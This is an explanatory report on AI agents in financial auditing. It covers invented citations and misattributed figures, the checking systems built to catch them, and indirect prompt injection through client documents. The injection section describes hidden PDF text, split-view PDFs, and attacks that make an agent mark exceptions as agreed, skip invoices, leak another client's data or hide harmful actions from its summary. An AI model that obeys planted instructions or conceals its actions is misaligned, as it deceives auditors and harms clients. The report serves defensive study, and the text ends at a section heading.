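The EY and KPMG findings come from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations. It therefore has a commercial reason to find many false citations, but readers can check much of its evidence themselves. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes and concluded that more than half of the titles in the report's reference table matched no real source. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* cited GPTZero's press release, which put the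 count at 16 of 27 citations. Raconteur reported that another four "may not exist online".

The 16 may include a few real articles. GPTZero labelled one reference as hallucinated because its link was dead, while noting that the publisher might have removed the page. But GPTZero could find no trace of a McKinsey report on loyalty economics that another reference cited, though it found the same reference in a blog post published six months before EY's report. An agent with web search could make the same mistake by copying a false citation from a real page. According to Information Age, EY Canada withdrew its report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

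In June 2026, GPTZero examined a KPMG report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers in the next instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It judged that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The Hungarian news site 444, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that KPMG had removed the report from its websites while it investigated, and that the bank UBS, Switzerland's federal railway and Transport for London had disputed the report's claims about them.

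GPTZero also checked whether 33 of the sources supported the claims attached to them. It judged that 12 did, seven partly did and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. In one case the report described a telecoms company's AI agents, but the agents in the source were human staff. The sample is small and the judgements are GPTZero's own, but in this report an accurate citation did not indicate that the source supported the claim.

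These cases don't show how often false references reach an audit file. People noticed them because the reports were public, and nobody has counted the reports from the same firms that contain no such errors. Audit work goes through more formal review than a marketing report does, but outside academics don't see workpapers, so they can't notice when one credits them with a book they didn't write.

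### How often models get references wrong

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that they could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35% for the five models first released in 2026, and only 32% of those models' responses were right in every detail. Fifty of the passages had originally carried an invented reference, which may have made a real match harder to find and raised the error rates.

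Models varied widely around this average, from 10% of references invented to 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 78% and 77% of responses. But Opus got the whole reference right in 55% of responses and Sonnet in only 20%, mostly because a typical response gave the right first author and made up the others. One model made a different kind of error, giving the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The equivalent in an audit file would be citing the right standard with the wrong paragraph number.

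Claude Opus 4.8 had a 10% rate partly because it refused to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references. A firm that compares models only on their error rates could mistake a model that often refuses to answer for one that answers accurately.

Tests like this measure a model working alone. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) points out that the error rates they find are probably an upper bound on the rate in published work, because people catch some of the errors. The study instead counts references in published papers that match no known source, before and after language models came into use, and attributes only the increase to the models. An audit firm could use the same method. Human auditors also cite wrong paragraphs, and the firm could measure how often by checking a sample of workpapers from before it had agents.

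Web search helps, but systems that use it still appear to invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. The researchers counted a link as invented if it was dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Between 3% and 13% of the links met that definition, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. These rates are much lower than 55%, but the difference doesn't measure the benefit of search because the two studies tested different models and counted different things.

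Longer research did not make the links more reliable. Rao and colleagues classed as invented 10.7% of links from two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, compared with 4.8% for eight simpler systems. Google's agent accounted for most of the difference, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%. Even at 4.8%, an audit file with 40 links would contain about two invented ones on average, and if the errors were independent, it would have an 86% chance of containing at least one.

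When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

Neither Topaz nor Rao studied accounting or measured whether real sources supported the claims attached to them. The closest field in Rao's tests was business, which had the lowest rate of dead links, at 5.4%. But an agent could give a working link to IFRS 15 and still cite the wrong paragraph.

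### Checking a citation, step by step

A firm can design the harness so that it doesn't rely on the model's memory for citations. The agent should submit each citation as separate fields: the framework, the standard, the paragraph, the edition, the words it relies on and the claim they support. Ordinary code can then check most of these fields against a library of standards the firm has licensed.

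The code first looks up the identifier in the library. A citation to IFRIC 31 fails because the library has no such entry. A paragraph number that is too high for the standard also fails, but paragraph 81 of IFRS 15 exists, so a citation to it passes. Checking links on the open web is a poor substitute because many professional standards require a login, and Rao's tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, partly because of paywalls.

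The lookup can also catch citations to the wrong framework if the audit team records which frameworks apply and the code rejects citations to any others. The team should record accounting and auditing frameworks separately, because a foreign company listed in New York may report under IFRS while its auditor follows PCAOB standards. A group with an American subsidiary may need both IFRS and US GAAP, in which case the code needs a separate list of frameworks for each company.

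The date check compares the standard's effective date with the client's accounting period. It would reject IAS 18 for Wexcombe, and it should also reject a text that is too new. Britain's FRS 102, which many private companies use instead of IFRS, has new revenue rules for periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026. A company with a year end of 31 March 2026 began its year in April 2025, so the old rules still apply unless it chose to adopt the new ones early. An agent that always retrieved the latest edition would apply the new rules even when the old ones were still in force for that company.

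Next, the code compares the quoted words with the cited paragraph. If the agent quotes the rule about control but cites paragraph 81, the comparison fails, and a search of the standard will find the words in paragraph 31. The match should be exact, apart from spacing and the style of quotation marks. Topaz and colleagues treated titles that were at least 90% similar as candidate matches, then reviewed each one by hand. Without that review, a 90% threshold would accept a long sentence that had lost the word "not". Requiring an exact match against the judgment would also have caught the false court quotation in Deloitte's Australian report.

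A genuine quotation can still be misleading. The agent might quote only the words about a right to payment from paragraph 38 and leave out the other indicators. The harness can prevent this by copying the whole paragraph from the library into the workpaper, which also lets a reviewer read the rule without opening another program.

A citation passes the support test if the passage, applied to the facts, justifies the claim. If it fails this or any earlier check, the agent should leave the authority blank and refer the question to a person. The harness should enforce this and limit the number of retries. Otherwise an agent might try one paragraph after another until something passes the mechanical checks, and a citation chosen this way is more likely to be irrelevant. Abstaining has drawbacks, as Claude Opus 4.8's refusals show, but an auditor who sees a blank field knows to look for an authority,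 and has less reason to look if the field contains a false one.

| Fault | Look up the identifier | Check the dates | Match the quotation | Test the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | Catches it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Wrong paragraph number | Only if the number doesn't exist | Misses it | Catches it if the agent quotes the right rule | Usually catches the rest |
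| Unsupported claim | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the quotation is genuine | Catches it if the judgement is sound |
| Superseded version | Only if the library has removed it | Catches it | Misses it | May miss it |
| Wrong framework | Catches it if the library applies the right filter | Misses it | Misses it | May miss it |

### Why the support test needs judgement

Code can establish that paragraph 38 mentions a right to payment, but the standard gives no formula for weighing that right against the other indicators. Someone therefore has to read the contract and decide when the customer could direct the use of the valves and obtain most of their benefits.

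The answer can also depend on a paragraph that the agent didn't cite. Suppose Wexcombe's finance director says that the customer's warehouse was full and the customer asked Wexcombe to keep the valves until April. Under paragraph B81 of IFRS 15's application guidance, a company may recognise revenue from such a "bill-and-hold" sale before delivery if there is a real reason for the arrangement, the goods are set apart for that customer and ready for delivery, and the company can't use them or sell them to anyone else. If all of this is true, and the customer otherwise had control by 31 March, the sale could belong in March. If the director made up the request after the auditor asked about the delivery note, it belongs in April. The standard's text is the same in both cases, so comparing the claim with it can't settle which month is right.

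A second model can compare each claim with its cited passage and flag obvious mismatches, such as a passage about human agents cited for a claim about AI agents. But it could also misread the standard in the same way as the first. Topaz and colleagues concluded that judging whether a paper supports a claim requires expert review. Checking claims against accounting standards is unlikely to be easier, because the standards contain exceptions and cross-references.

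A firm can make the expert's job smaller by splitting the claim into the accounting rule and the facts it is applied to. A reviewer can check "revenue follows control" against IFRS 15 in a minute, but checking "the customer obtained control on 2 April" in the Wexcombe case requires the contract and the delivery note. When an agent puts both into one sentence and cites only the standard, the factual half looks better supported than it is.

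These checks start from a citation the agent made, so they can't detect an authority it left out. If the agent never mentions bill-and-hold sales, every reference in the workpaper could be correct and the conclusion still wrong. For common questions, the firm's technical staff can list the paragraphs that any answer must address, and code can check that the agent has addressed each one. For unusual transactions, no such list will exist, and the auditor has to know the standard well enough to notice what is missing.

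## Figures that do not match the client's evidence

A figure in the factual half of a claim can be wrong even when it appears in the client's documents. Suppose Wexcombe's £180,000 invoice of 30 March consists of £150,000 for valves and £30,000 of value added tax (VAT). An agent that spots the late delivery might write "March revenue overstated by £180,000". A reviewer would find 180 in the receivables ledger and £180,000 on the invoice, and might well tick the figure. But Wexcombe collects the tax for the government and doesn't count it as revenue, so the overstatement is £150,000.

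### Right number, wrong account

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, call this kind of error "right number, wrong account". They asked agents 540 questions about filings by American companies and fund managers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then checked what each number in the answers referred to. A number can belong to the wrong entity, account, period, unit or scope (how much of an organisation or list it covers). The table gives real failures from their tests, with an invented equivalent at Wexcombe.

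| What was wrong | The agent's answer | What the filings showed | Equivalent at Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | The Point72 investment group held 256 Take-Two shares | One member firm held 256; the group held 2,854,645 | £4.1m, the total of the 22 large invoices, given as all receivables |
| Account | ExxonMobil had $4,892m of debt due within a year | That was only the long-term debt falling due; the total was $4,955m | £180,000 given as revenue when it includes VAT |
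| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt was $7,832m at the end of fiscal 2026 | That was a first-quarter figure; the year-end figure was $9,227m | Last year's receivables given as this year's |
| Unit | A JPMorgan pay table showed $0.54 million | It showed $542 | 18,600 read as £18,600 |

A search of the cited filing would find the first three figures exactly as the agents gave them. In a long document, it might find almost any figure. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), an unreviewed test by a consultancy, reports that a source check caught 57.4% of wrong answers when it searched part of each filing and 3.6% when it searched the whole filing. Comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one would reject the 256 shares but not explain the mistake, and in an audit nobody has the correct answers in advance.

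Zhu and colleagues therefore give each number three separate verdicts. A number passes on *value* if its digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is right. It passes on *binding* if it refers to the entity, account, period, unit and scope given for it in the answer. It passes on *support* if the source is authoritative, current, and backs both the number and its meaning. The figure of 256 shares passes on value, because the agent copied it exactly, but fails on binding and support.

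The rate of right-number, wrong-account errors is the share of numbers that pass on value but fail on binding:

rate = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

Here N is the number of figures checked. Vᵢ is 1 if figure *i* passes on value and 0 if it fails, and Bᵢ is defined the same way for binding. This can't be calculated from the separate pass rates alone. Zhu and colleagues imagine two sets of 100 figures that both score 90% on value and 90% on binding. In one set, the same ten figures fail both checks, so a reviewer who compares only the digits catches every error. In the other, ten figures fail on value and a different ten fail on binding, so the same reviewer misses half the errors.

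### How often the meaning is wrong

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested three models in the same harness. Each model searched the filings, quoted the lines it needed, chose units and formulas, and wrote a short report.

| Share of figures checked | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on value, all questions | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Right number, wrong account, all questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
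| The same, financial statements only | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| The same, fund managers' holdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| The same, holdings of a whole group | 51% | 58% | 57% |

Claude and GPT did well on financial statements, where the meaning of a number usually appears next to it. If the Wexcombe test took one figure from each of its 66 documents, their error rates would still produce about one such error per test for Claude and one every two tests for GPT. Client records may well be harder than published accounts.

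The questions about fund managers' holdings depended on rules that didn't appear beside the figures. For example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars afterwards, but the rows the agents read gave no unit. An agent could misread the unit in Wexcombe's ledger too. If it took the 4,100 for the 22 large invoices as pounds, it would conclude that they were far below materiality and not worth testing.

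Group totals were the hardest, and half of the errors on them came from reporting one firm's holding as the group's. Claude gave Prudential's group holding of Broadcom as 23,240,649 shares, but that was the holding of one affiliate, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203. Nothing about the smaller number looks odd. An agent auditing a group of companies could make the same mistake with receivables. It could also overstate the total by adding up every subsidiary's ledger, because group accounts leave out what the companies owe one another.

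In 37 cases, the agent gave the correct value by luck, because it took the value from the wrong place, usually a document for another year. One agent was asked about a limit in Apple's executive pay plan for fiscal 2022 and copied 50% from the fiscal 2024 document, where the limit happened to be the same. An auditor would still have a gap in the evidence, and a reviewer who compared only the answers would not notice it.

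These rates are less exact than they look. The group questions drew on only nine usable groups, and some errors arose because the search never gave the agent the records it needed. The scoring software also made mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in it, Claude's pass rate on binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change in Claude's answers. A financial analyst's review of 360 figures suggests that about a fifth of the figures the corrected software fails on binding should have passed, and about 5% of those it passes should have failed. An audit firm that measures its own agent should expect to spend some time fixing errors in its scoring software.

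### Where wrong answers begin

An agent's answer can also go wrong before it states any figure. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the earliest mistake in each wrong answer among 357 recorded runs by financial agents built on five different models. The company Snorkel AI published the runs in a dataset that labels 190 of them as wrong.

| Error type | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
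|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the figure | 145 | 76.3% |
| Financial-model fidelity | Wrong definition, formula, method or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Figures differed in entity, unit, metric or basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Temporal integrity | The period was wrong, out of date or not yet available | 3 | 1.6% |
| Accounting integrity | Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

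Only two of the 190 errors were in the calculation itself, so rechecking the agents' arithmetic would have caught about 1% of them. Giving an agent a calculator is therefore unlikely to make it safe.

In one run, the agent was asked whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, and it compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. That comparison is unsound even if both figures are correct for their years. In another run, the agent was asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was. It divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the total for the reportable segments, which it had also retrieved and which gives 17.5%. Many people would have chosen the same denominator as the agent. An auditor who wants a particular ratio has to define it before the test, because finding the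 figures doesn't establish which one belongs in the formula.

In a more damaging mistake, the agent queried the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

The percentages are rough because a single call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, assigned each label, and nobody checked the labels. Each run also received only one label, for its earliest error, which probably overstates the share of source errors because an agent looks for evidence before it calculates. The types also overlap, since the Walmart-Tesla comparison could count as a wrong period or as figures that aren't comparable. But even if the true share of calculation errors were five times as high, recalculation would miss about 95% of the wrong answers.

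### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

Guan and colleagues also gave the name FinVerify to the checking system they built from this study. A model first reads the question, the evidence and the agent's answer, then fills in a structured record. The record lists the metric, the calculation and, for each number, a word-for-word quotation from the evidence with the period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis.

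Ordinary code then looks for each quotation in the evidence and discards any that are absent or don't contain the number they should support. The model therefore can't back up a figure with a passage it invented, though it can still attach the wrong year or unit to a genuine passage. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

Fixed rules determine which checks apply, so the model can't skip any of them. Every number needs a source check. If the agent calculated something, the code repeats the calculation. If the question includes a cut-off date, the code checks that the cited documents were public by then. Comparability checks apply when figures should share a period, unit or other attribute, or when the question specifies a unit. A formula check applies when the system's registry defines the metric or the question includes a definition.

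FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies. It rejects the answer if a check proves a violation. If no check proves a violation but required evidence is missing, it abstains and leaves the decision to a person.

The formula check can find errors that the other checks miss. A model was asked for Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025 and answered $8,946m, which the system reconstructed as 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102. The answer left out inventory of $4,804m, so the correct total was $13,750m. The other checks would miss this because all four numbers were in the filing, they had the same date and unit, and the addition was right. The formula check uses XBRL, the tagging language in which American listed companies file their accounts. XBRL labels each number with its company, account, period and unit, and a filing can state which items make up a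 total. Texas Instruments' filing listed five items for this one. FinVerify rejected the answer because it allows a difference of only one part in 10,000, about $1.4m here.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a model judge, which reads the evidence and the answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

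| Answers checked | Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 agent runs, 190 wrong | FinVerify | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% |
| | Model judge | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% |
| 600 answers on XBRL filings, 99 wrong | FinVerify | 1 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% |
| | Model judge | 4 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% |
| 67 answers on passages from filings, 22 wrong | FinVerify | 4 | 6 | 17 | 87.9% |
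| | Model judge | 10 | 22 | 0 | 69.7% |
| 600 answers on text and tables (TAT-QA), 59 wrong | FinVerify | 43 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% |
| | Model judge | 15 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% |

On the agent runs, FinVerify accepted 11% of the wrong answers, while the judge accepted 63%. But FinVerify also rejected 200 answers, 65 of them correct, and abstained on another 67. A reviewer who checked all of these would look at three-quarters of the answers, and 21 of the 90 left unchecked would still be wrong. An audit firm could use such a system to decide what to review first, but it could hardly rely on the accepted answers without further review.

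The 20-point gap in precision probably overstates FinVerify's advantage. FinVerify could read the filing tables behind the agents' tools, whereas the judge had only the recorded run. Guan and colleagues also derived the five error types from the same 190 wrong runs they used in the test.

The XBRL result looks much better, but the task was easier, since accepting every numerical answer would have given 83.9% precision. The judge also accepted very few wrong answers there. FinVerify's advantage was that it rejected only 17 correct answers, while the judge rejected 247, about half of the correct answers.

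Structured filings suit this method because their tags already contain much of the information it needs. On the TAT-QA finance questions, which provide only a passage and a table, FinVerify accepted 43 of the 54 wrong answers that contained a number. The judge accepted only 15 of these, but nine in ten of the answers it rejected were correct.

A scanned invoice is more like the passage and table than like an XBRL filing. It has no tags, so a model must decide which amount is the net price, which is the tax and which of three dates is the delivery date. The code can search for a quotation only in the converted text. If the converter turned £180,000 into £18,000, the quotation would match the faulty text and pass. It still helps to check that the net price and the tax add up to the total. But an invoice rarely comes with a list like Texas Instruments' list of components, which would reveal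 a missing page of items. A firm could make the system abstain whenever a scan was unclear, but it would then have to pay people to read them.

### Tests on audit tasks

Early tests found that models could detect errors in a set of accounts but usually could not complete the steps needed to resolve them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, inserted errors into the financial statements of large listed companies and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a list of transactions. Both models flagged every faulty statement and cleared every correct one. When a statement contained one error, GPT-4 identified the affected line 74% of the time, but it completed the whole task, which included explaining the error, citing the relevant standard and correcting the statement, in only 4.1% of cases. With several errors, the completion rate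 fell to 3.0%.

The perfect detection rate reflects the design of the test more than the ability of the models. GPT-4 had written the transactions to add up exactly to each line of the statements, so almost any inserted error would break a sum. The researchers could not use real transactions, which companies keep confidential, and acknowledged that a real ledger would be too large to put directly into the model's context window.

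More recent tests use real filings and give the models tools. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 cases in which rule-checking software had found an inconsistency in an XBRL filing. In a typical case, a filing might report assets of 100 when the components add up to 105. The system has to give the reported value and the value the rules imply. Two agents investigate each case, a third sends them back if they disagree, and ordinary code does the calculations.

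With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AuditFlow got both values right in 87.7% of cases, compared with 86.7% for its code without any language model. The three agents corrected 11 of the code's mistakes and introduced one new one. With three of the other five models, the complete system did worse than the code alone.

The agents were more useful when the code had gaps. In a sample of 300 cases, Wang and colleagues restricted the check for forbidden negative values, then let the agents report violations it had missed. This raised accuracy from 69.7% to 84.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it from 68.3% to 59.7% with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. The restricted version is probably the better guide to an audit, since a firm won't have a check ready for every oddity in a new client's ledger. The firm would have to test whether its own model's judgement raises or lowers accuracy.

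AuditFlow's tools still helped more capable models. On 100 difficult cases, Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 83 correct to 91 with the tools, and GPT-6 Astra from 85 to 93. But every case in these tests contained an inconsistency, so the scores don't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on a correct filing.

Agents do much worse when they have to work out the checking procedure themselves. The auditing task in *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 67 cases from 50 filings. Agents receive tools to look up facts and follow the links between accounts, but no ready-made checks. Across 30 combinations of model and harness, the best averaged 54.73% over three runs, or about 37 of the 67 cases, and most of the failures were calculation errors. *Herculean* counts any wrong recomputed value as a calculation error, even when the agent left out a component and added the rest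 correctly, which may explain why such errors made up only a tiny share in FinVerify's study.

The harness made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.9% in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls and 46.8% in OpenClaw, a more elaborate agent framework. In the simple loop, its answers were in an invalid format in 59% of cases. Peng and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, and newer ones would probably score higher. Their results aren't directly comparable with AuditFlow's because the cases differ. But ready-made checks may explain much of the gap between the two, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 88.7% to 62.0% on a 300-case sample when Wang and colleagues removed AuditFlow's checking code.

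### What carries over to a client's ledger

A ledger is easier to check against than a scanned invoice, because each row already has fields for the company, account, date and amount. When the agent gets a figure from a ledger query, the harness can save these fields with the figure without asking the model to describe it. The agent then refers to the saved record in its workpaper, and code compares the record with the claim. "Revenue overstated by £180,000" would fail, because the record says trade receivables. The harness could then look up the matching revenue entry and find £150,000. (None of this helps if the query itself was wrong, so the harness also needs to check the call before it runs.)

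The firm can check totals in much the same way as FinVerify did for Texas Instruments. Wexcombe's 1,240 open invoices should add up to 18,600, and this should equal the receivables figure in the trial balance, which lists every balance in the ledger. XBRL filings draw on a shared set of tags, but each client organises its ledger in its own way, so someone has to map each ledger account to a line of the financial statements. If that person puts a loan to a director under trade receivables, every figure that relies on the mapping will pass the check even though it is wrong.

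The biggest difference is that Zhu, Guan and their colleagues treat the company's filing as correct and ask whether the agent reported it faithfully, whereas an auditor has to find out whether the company's figures are correct. Suppose Wexcombe's ledger contains a false £12,000 invoice that only outside evidence can expose. If the agent reported it as £12,000 of trade receivables at 31 March 2026, the figure would pass on value, binding and support. The firm should therefore record separately, for each figure, whether the workpaper agrees with the ledger and whether the ledger agrees with the outside evidence, because a single tick would not show which of these the agent had checked.

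Neither check catches a figure that the agent leaves out. For multi-part answers, FinVerify identifies the facts the question requires and rejects an answer that omits one. An audit firm can do this more simply for a routine test, because it knows the required figures in advance. The test of Wexcombe's 22 large invoices needs an amount, a delivery date and a later receipt for each, or 66 entries in total. Code can keep the workpaper open until every entry is either filled in or has an explanation for being blank.

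## Instructions planted in client documents

Code can keep a workpaper open until the agent has filled in all 66 entries, but it can't determine why the agent wrote "agreed" in one of them. The agent may have compared the documents, or it may have followed an instruction in one of them. Security engineers call the second case indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from material the agent reads and not from the person using it.

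### Why a model can't keep evidence and orders apart

A database can keep commands separate from data. When a program looks up a customer, the programmer can write the query with a placeholder for the name and send the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if someone has typed a command there. This prevents SQL injection, an older attack named after the language of database queries.

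David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can prevent SQL injection. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

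Developers train models to rank the user's instructions above text from documents, and the harness can label which text is which. These measures make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces.

The firm can't delete every instruction from the evidence either. An invoice normally includes an instruction to pay within 30 days. The agent has to understand that instruction to judge whether the debt is overdue, but it shouldn't try to pay.

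### How an invoice reaches the model

When Wexcombe uploads the £180,000 invoice as a PDF, a converter extracts the text. If the PDF is a scan, the converter recognises letters in an image. Otherwise it reads character codes stored in the file and looks up the letter for each one. The output is usually plain text, without colours, font sizes or positions on the page.

When the agent requests the invoice, the harness pastes passages from this string into the model's input beside the firm's instructions, and the model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

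After conversion to text, white letters on a white background look the same as black ones. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that the conversion can discard the evidence that a human reader never saw the text. The auditor sees the invoice page while the model reads the extracted string, and normally nobody compares the two.

### Where an instruction can sit

An attacker can hide an instruction in a PDF by making the text white, shrinking it until it is unreadable, covering it with a picture or placing it beyond the edge of the page. Files also have metadata, such as title and author fields, which some converters include in their output. A spreadsheet can hold instructions in comments, hidden sheets or cells far from the main table, and few people would check all of these in a list of 1,240 invoices. In an email thread, the instruction could be in an old message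 quoted below the reply.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds database records and responses from other software to the list. The attacker only needs a way to put text somewhere the agent will look, not access to the auditor's conversation with the agent. In Wexcombe's ledger, that could be the description field of an invoice. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks on financial systems in which attackers use invisible or look-alike characters to get past filters.

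Planted instructions can work even when the text is visible. The test emails in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) had to read like ordinary business correspondence, on topics such as unpaid invoices and audit requests. Each attack had to match a harmless email in tone and structure, differ from it in length by no more than 15 words, and avoid mentioning models or prompts. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a plausible invoice with the attacker's request at the bottom worked against several models, including Claude Opus 4.7. An attentive auditor would probably notice a sentence addressed to an AI, but might well overlook a request that reads like ordinary business text.

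### When the page and the extracted text differ

A PDF stores the appearance of its text separately from the information used to extract it. The font turns each character code into a shape on the page, while a separate table can turn the same code into a letter for searching and copying. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a phrase, which helps screen readers. The PDF standard doesn't require the visible and extracted versions to match, so Wexcombe's delivery note could show 2 April on the page and give the extraction software 30 March.

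Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call such files split-view PDFs. In their June study, they generated 532 groups of test files from a machine-readable index of the PDF standard. Different programs extracted different text from 72 of the groups. They reduced these cases to 25 distinct differences between the displayed page and the extracted text, and found no close equivalent of 14 of them in earlier research.

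| Type of gap | Number | What happens | Possible effect at Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | 3 | The file supplies different text for visible characters | A delivery date of 2 April becomes 30 March |
| Hidden text | 11 | The software extracts text that the page doesn't show | A remittance advice gains a payment that nobody made |
| Reading order | 3 | The software reads visible words in the wrong order | A balance moves to a different customer |
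| Font decoding | 8 | The font information is incomplete or unusual, and the software guesses wrong | An invoice number becomes a different one |

Liu and Ming first tested 16 programs and conversion tools that read PDFs. All were vulnerable to some of the gaps, ranging from nine in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in PDFium, an open-source engine.

They then gave one-page documents to seven commercial AI services, selected in March 2026, and asked for a summary or a short answer. The number of gaps for which a service repeated the attacker's version at least once in ten tries ranged from 12 (Gemini 3) to 21 (GPT-5.4). Of the 169 combinations of gap, service and task that met this threshold, 161 worked at least eight times in ten. The false version never appeared in 1,260 runs on the same documents without the gaps.

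The false text in these documents was an ordinary claim or answer, and the models reported it as part of the document without being instructed to. A filter that looked only for commands would miss the altered delivery date, and so would a search for the quoted date in the extracted text, because the altered date appears there.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily help, because the damage happens before the model reads anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ in ability but were vulnerable to the same 15 of the 25 gaps. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. None of the 25 worked on Gemini 3's chat website in documents of up to 80 pages, apparently because it was reading images of the pages. At 120 pages, 21 worked, and the site gave the user no sign that anything had changed. A long loan agreement could easily exceed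 that length.

Liu and Ming made their own test documents and did not test an audit platform, so a firm would have to test its own converter to learn which gaps affect it. Some of the gaps it finds might be accidental. Nearly 7% of the 4,722 academic papers in Liu and Ming's sample had fonts that forced extraction software to guess at characters, and the 30 flagged files they checked by hand were all harmless.

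*CrackedPDFs*, from July 2026, covers the narrower problem of detecting hidden instructions before conversion. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 originals, including invoices, receipts and business memos. A third of the files contained a hidden instruction, for example in white or tiny letters. The rest were clean originals or harmless variants of them.

In a test on 2,919 files, PromptGuard, a Meta filter that checks only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hidden instructions. A detector that also checked the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 and raised 78 false alarms. The published accuracy figures imply that this detector flagged about 8% of the harmless variants and almost none of the clean originals.

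The detector did much worse on some attacks that the researchers had kept out of its training. When the instruction was an acrostic, it ranked the harmful file above its harmless variant only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. A simpler text-only detector scored perfectly on the main test, but it had learned to recognise wording that the researchers' generator left in the files. An audit firm that tests a filter only on attacks it wrote could overestimate the filter for the same reason. *CrackedPDFs* doesn't measure whether a model would obey the instructions.

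### What an attacker would want from an audit

A dishonest client would most want the agent to find an exception but record the item as agreed. The client could supply all the requested documents, and the log would show that the agent opened them.

Leaving an item out of the sample might be even harder to notice, because the workpaper would have no entry for it. If the agent chooses the sample and follows an instruction in the ledger to skip certain invoices, testing the sample can't reveal anything wrong with them.

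An attacker might plant instructions in Wexcombe's documents to get another client's data. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes injection as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An audit agent could leak the other client's data unless the harness restricts each engagement to its own client's files. Even a routine request for a missing document could carry that data out of the firm.

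An agent can do what the attacker wants and still complete the user's task. *SecPO* (2026) examined 140 successful attacks on a model that its developers had trained to resist injection, and in 75 of them the model also completed the user's task. In one case, a project's instructions file added an unrelated programming step, and the model carried it out along with the repair the user had requested.

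Attackers can also try to stop the agent's final answer from revealing the harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no clue in its response to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An audit reviewer who reads only the agent's summary could likewise miss a harmful action.

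### One sentence in a receivables confirmation

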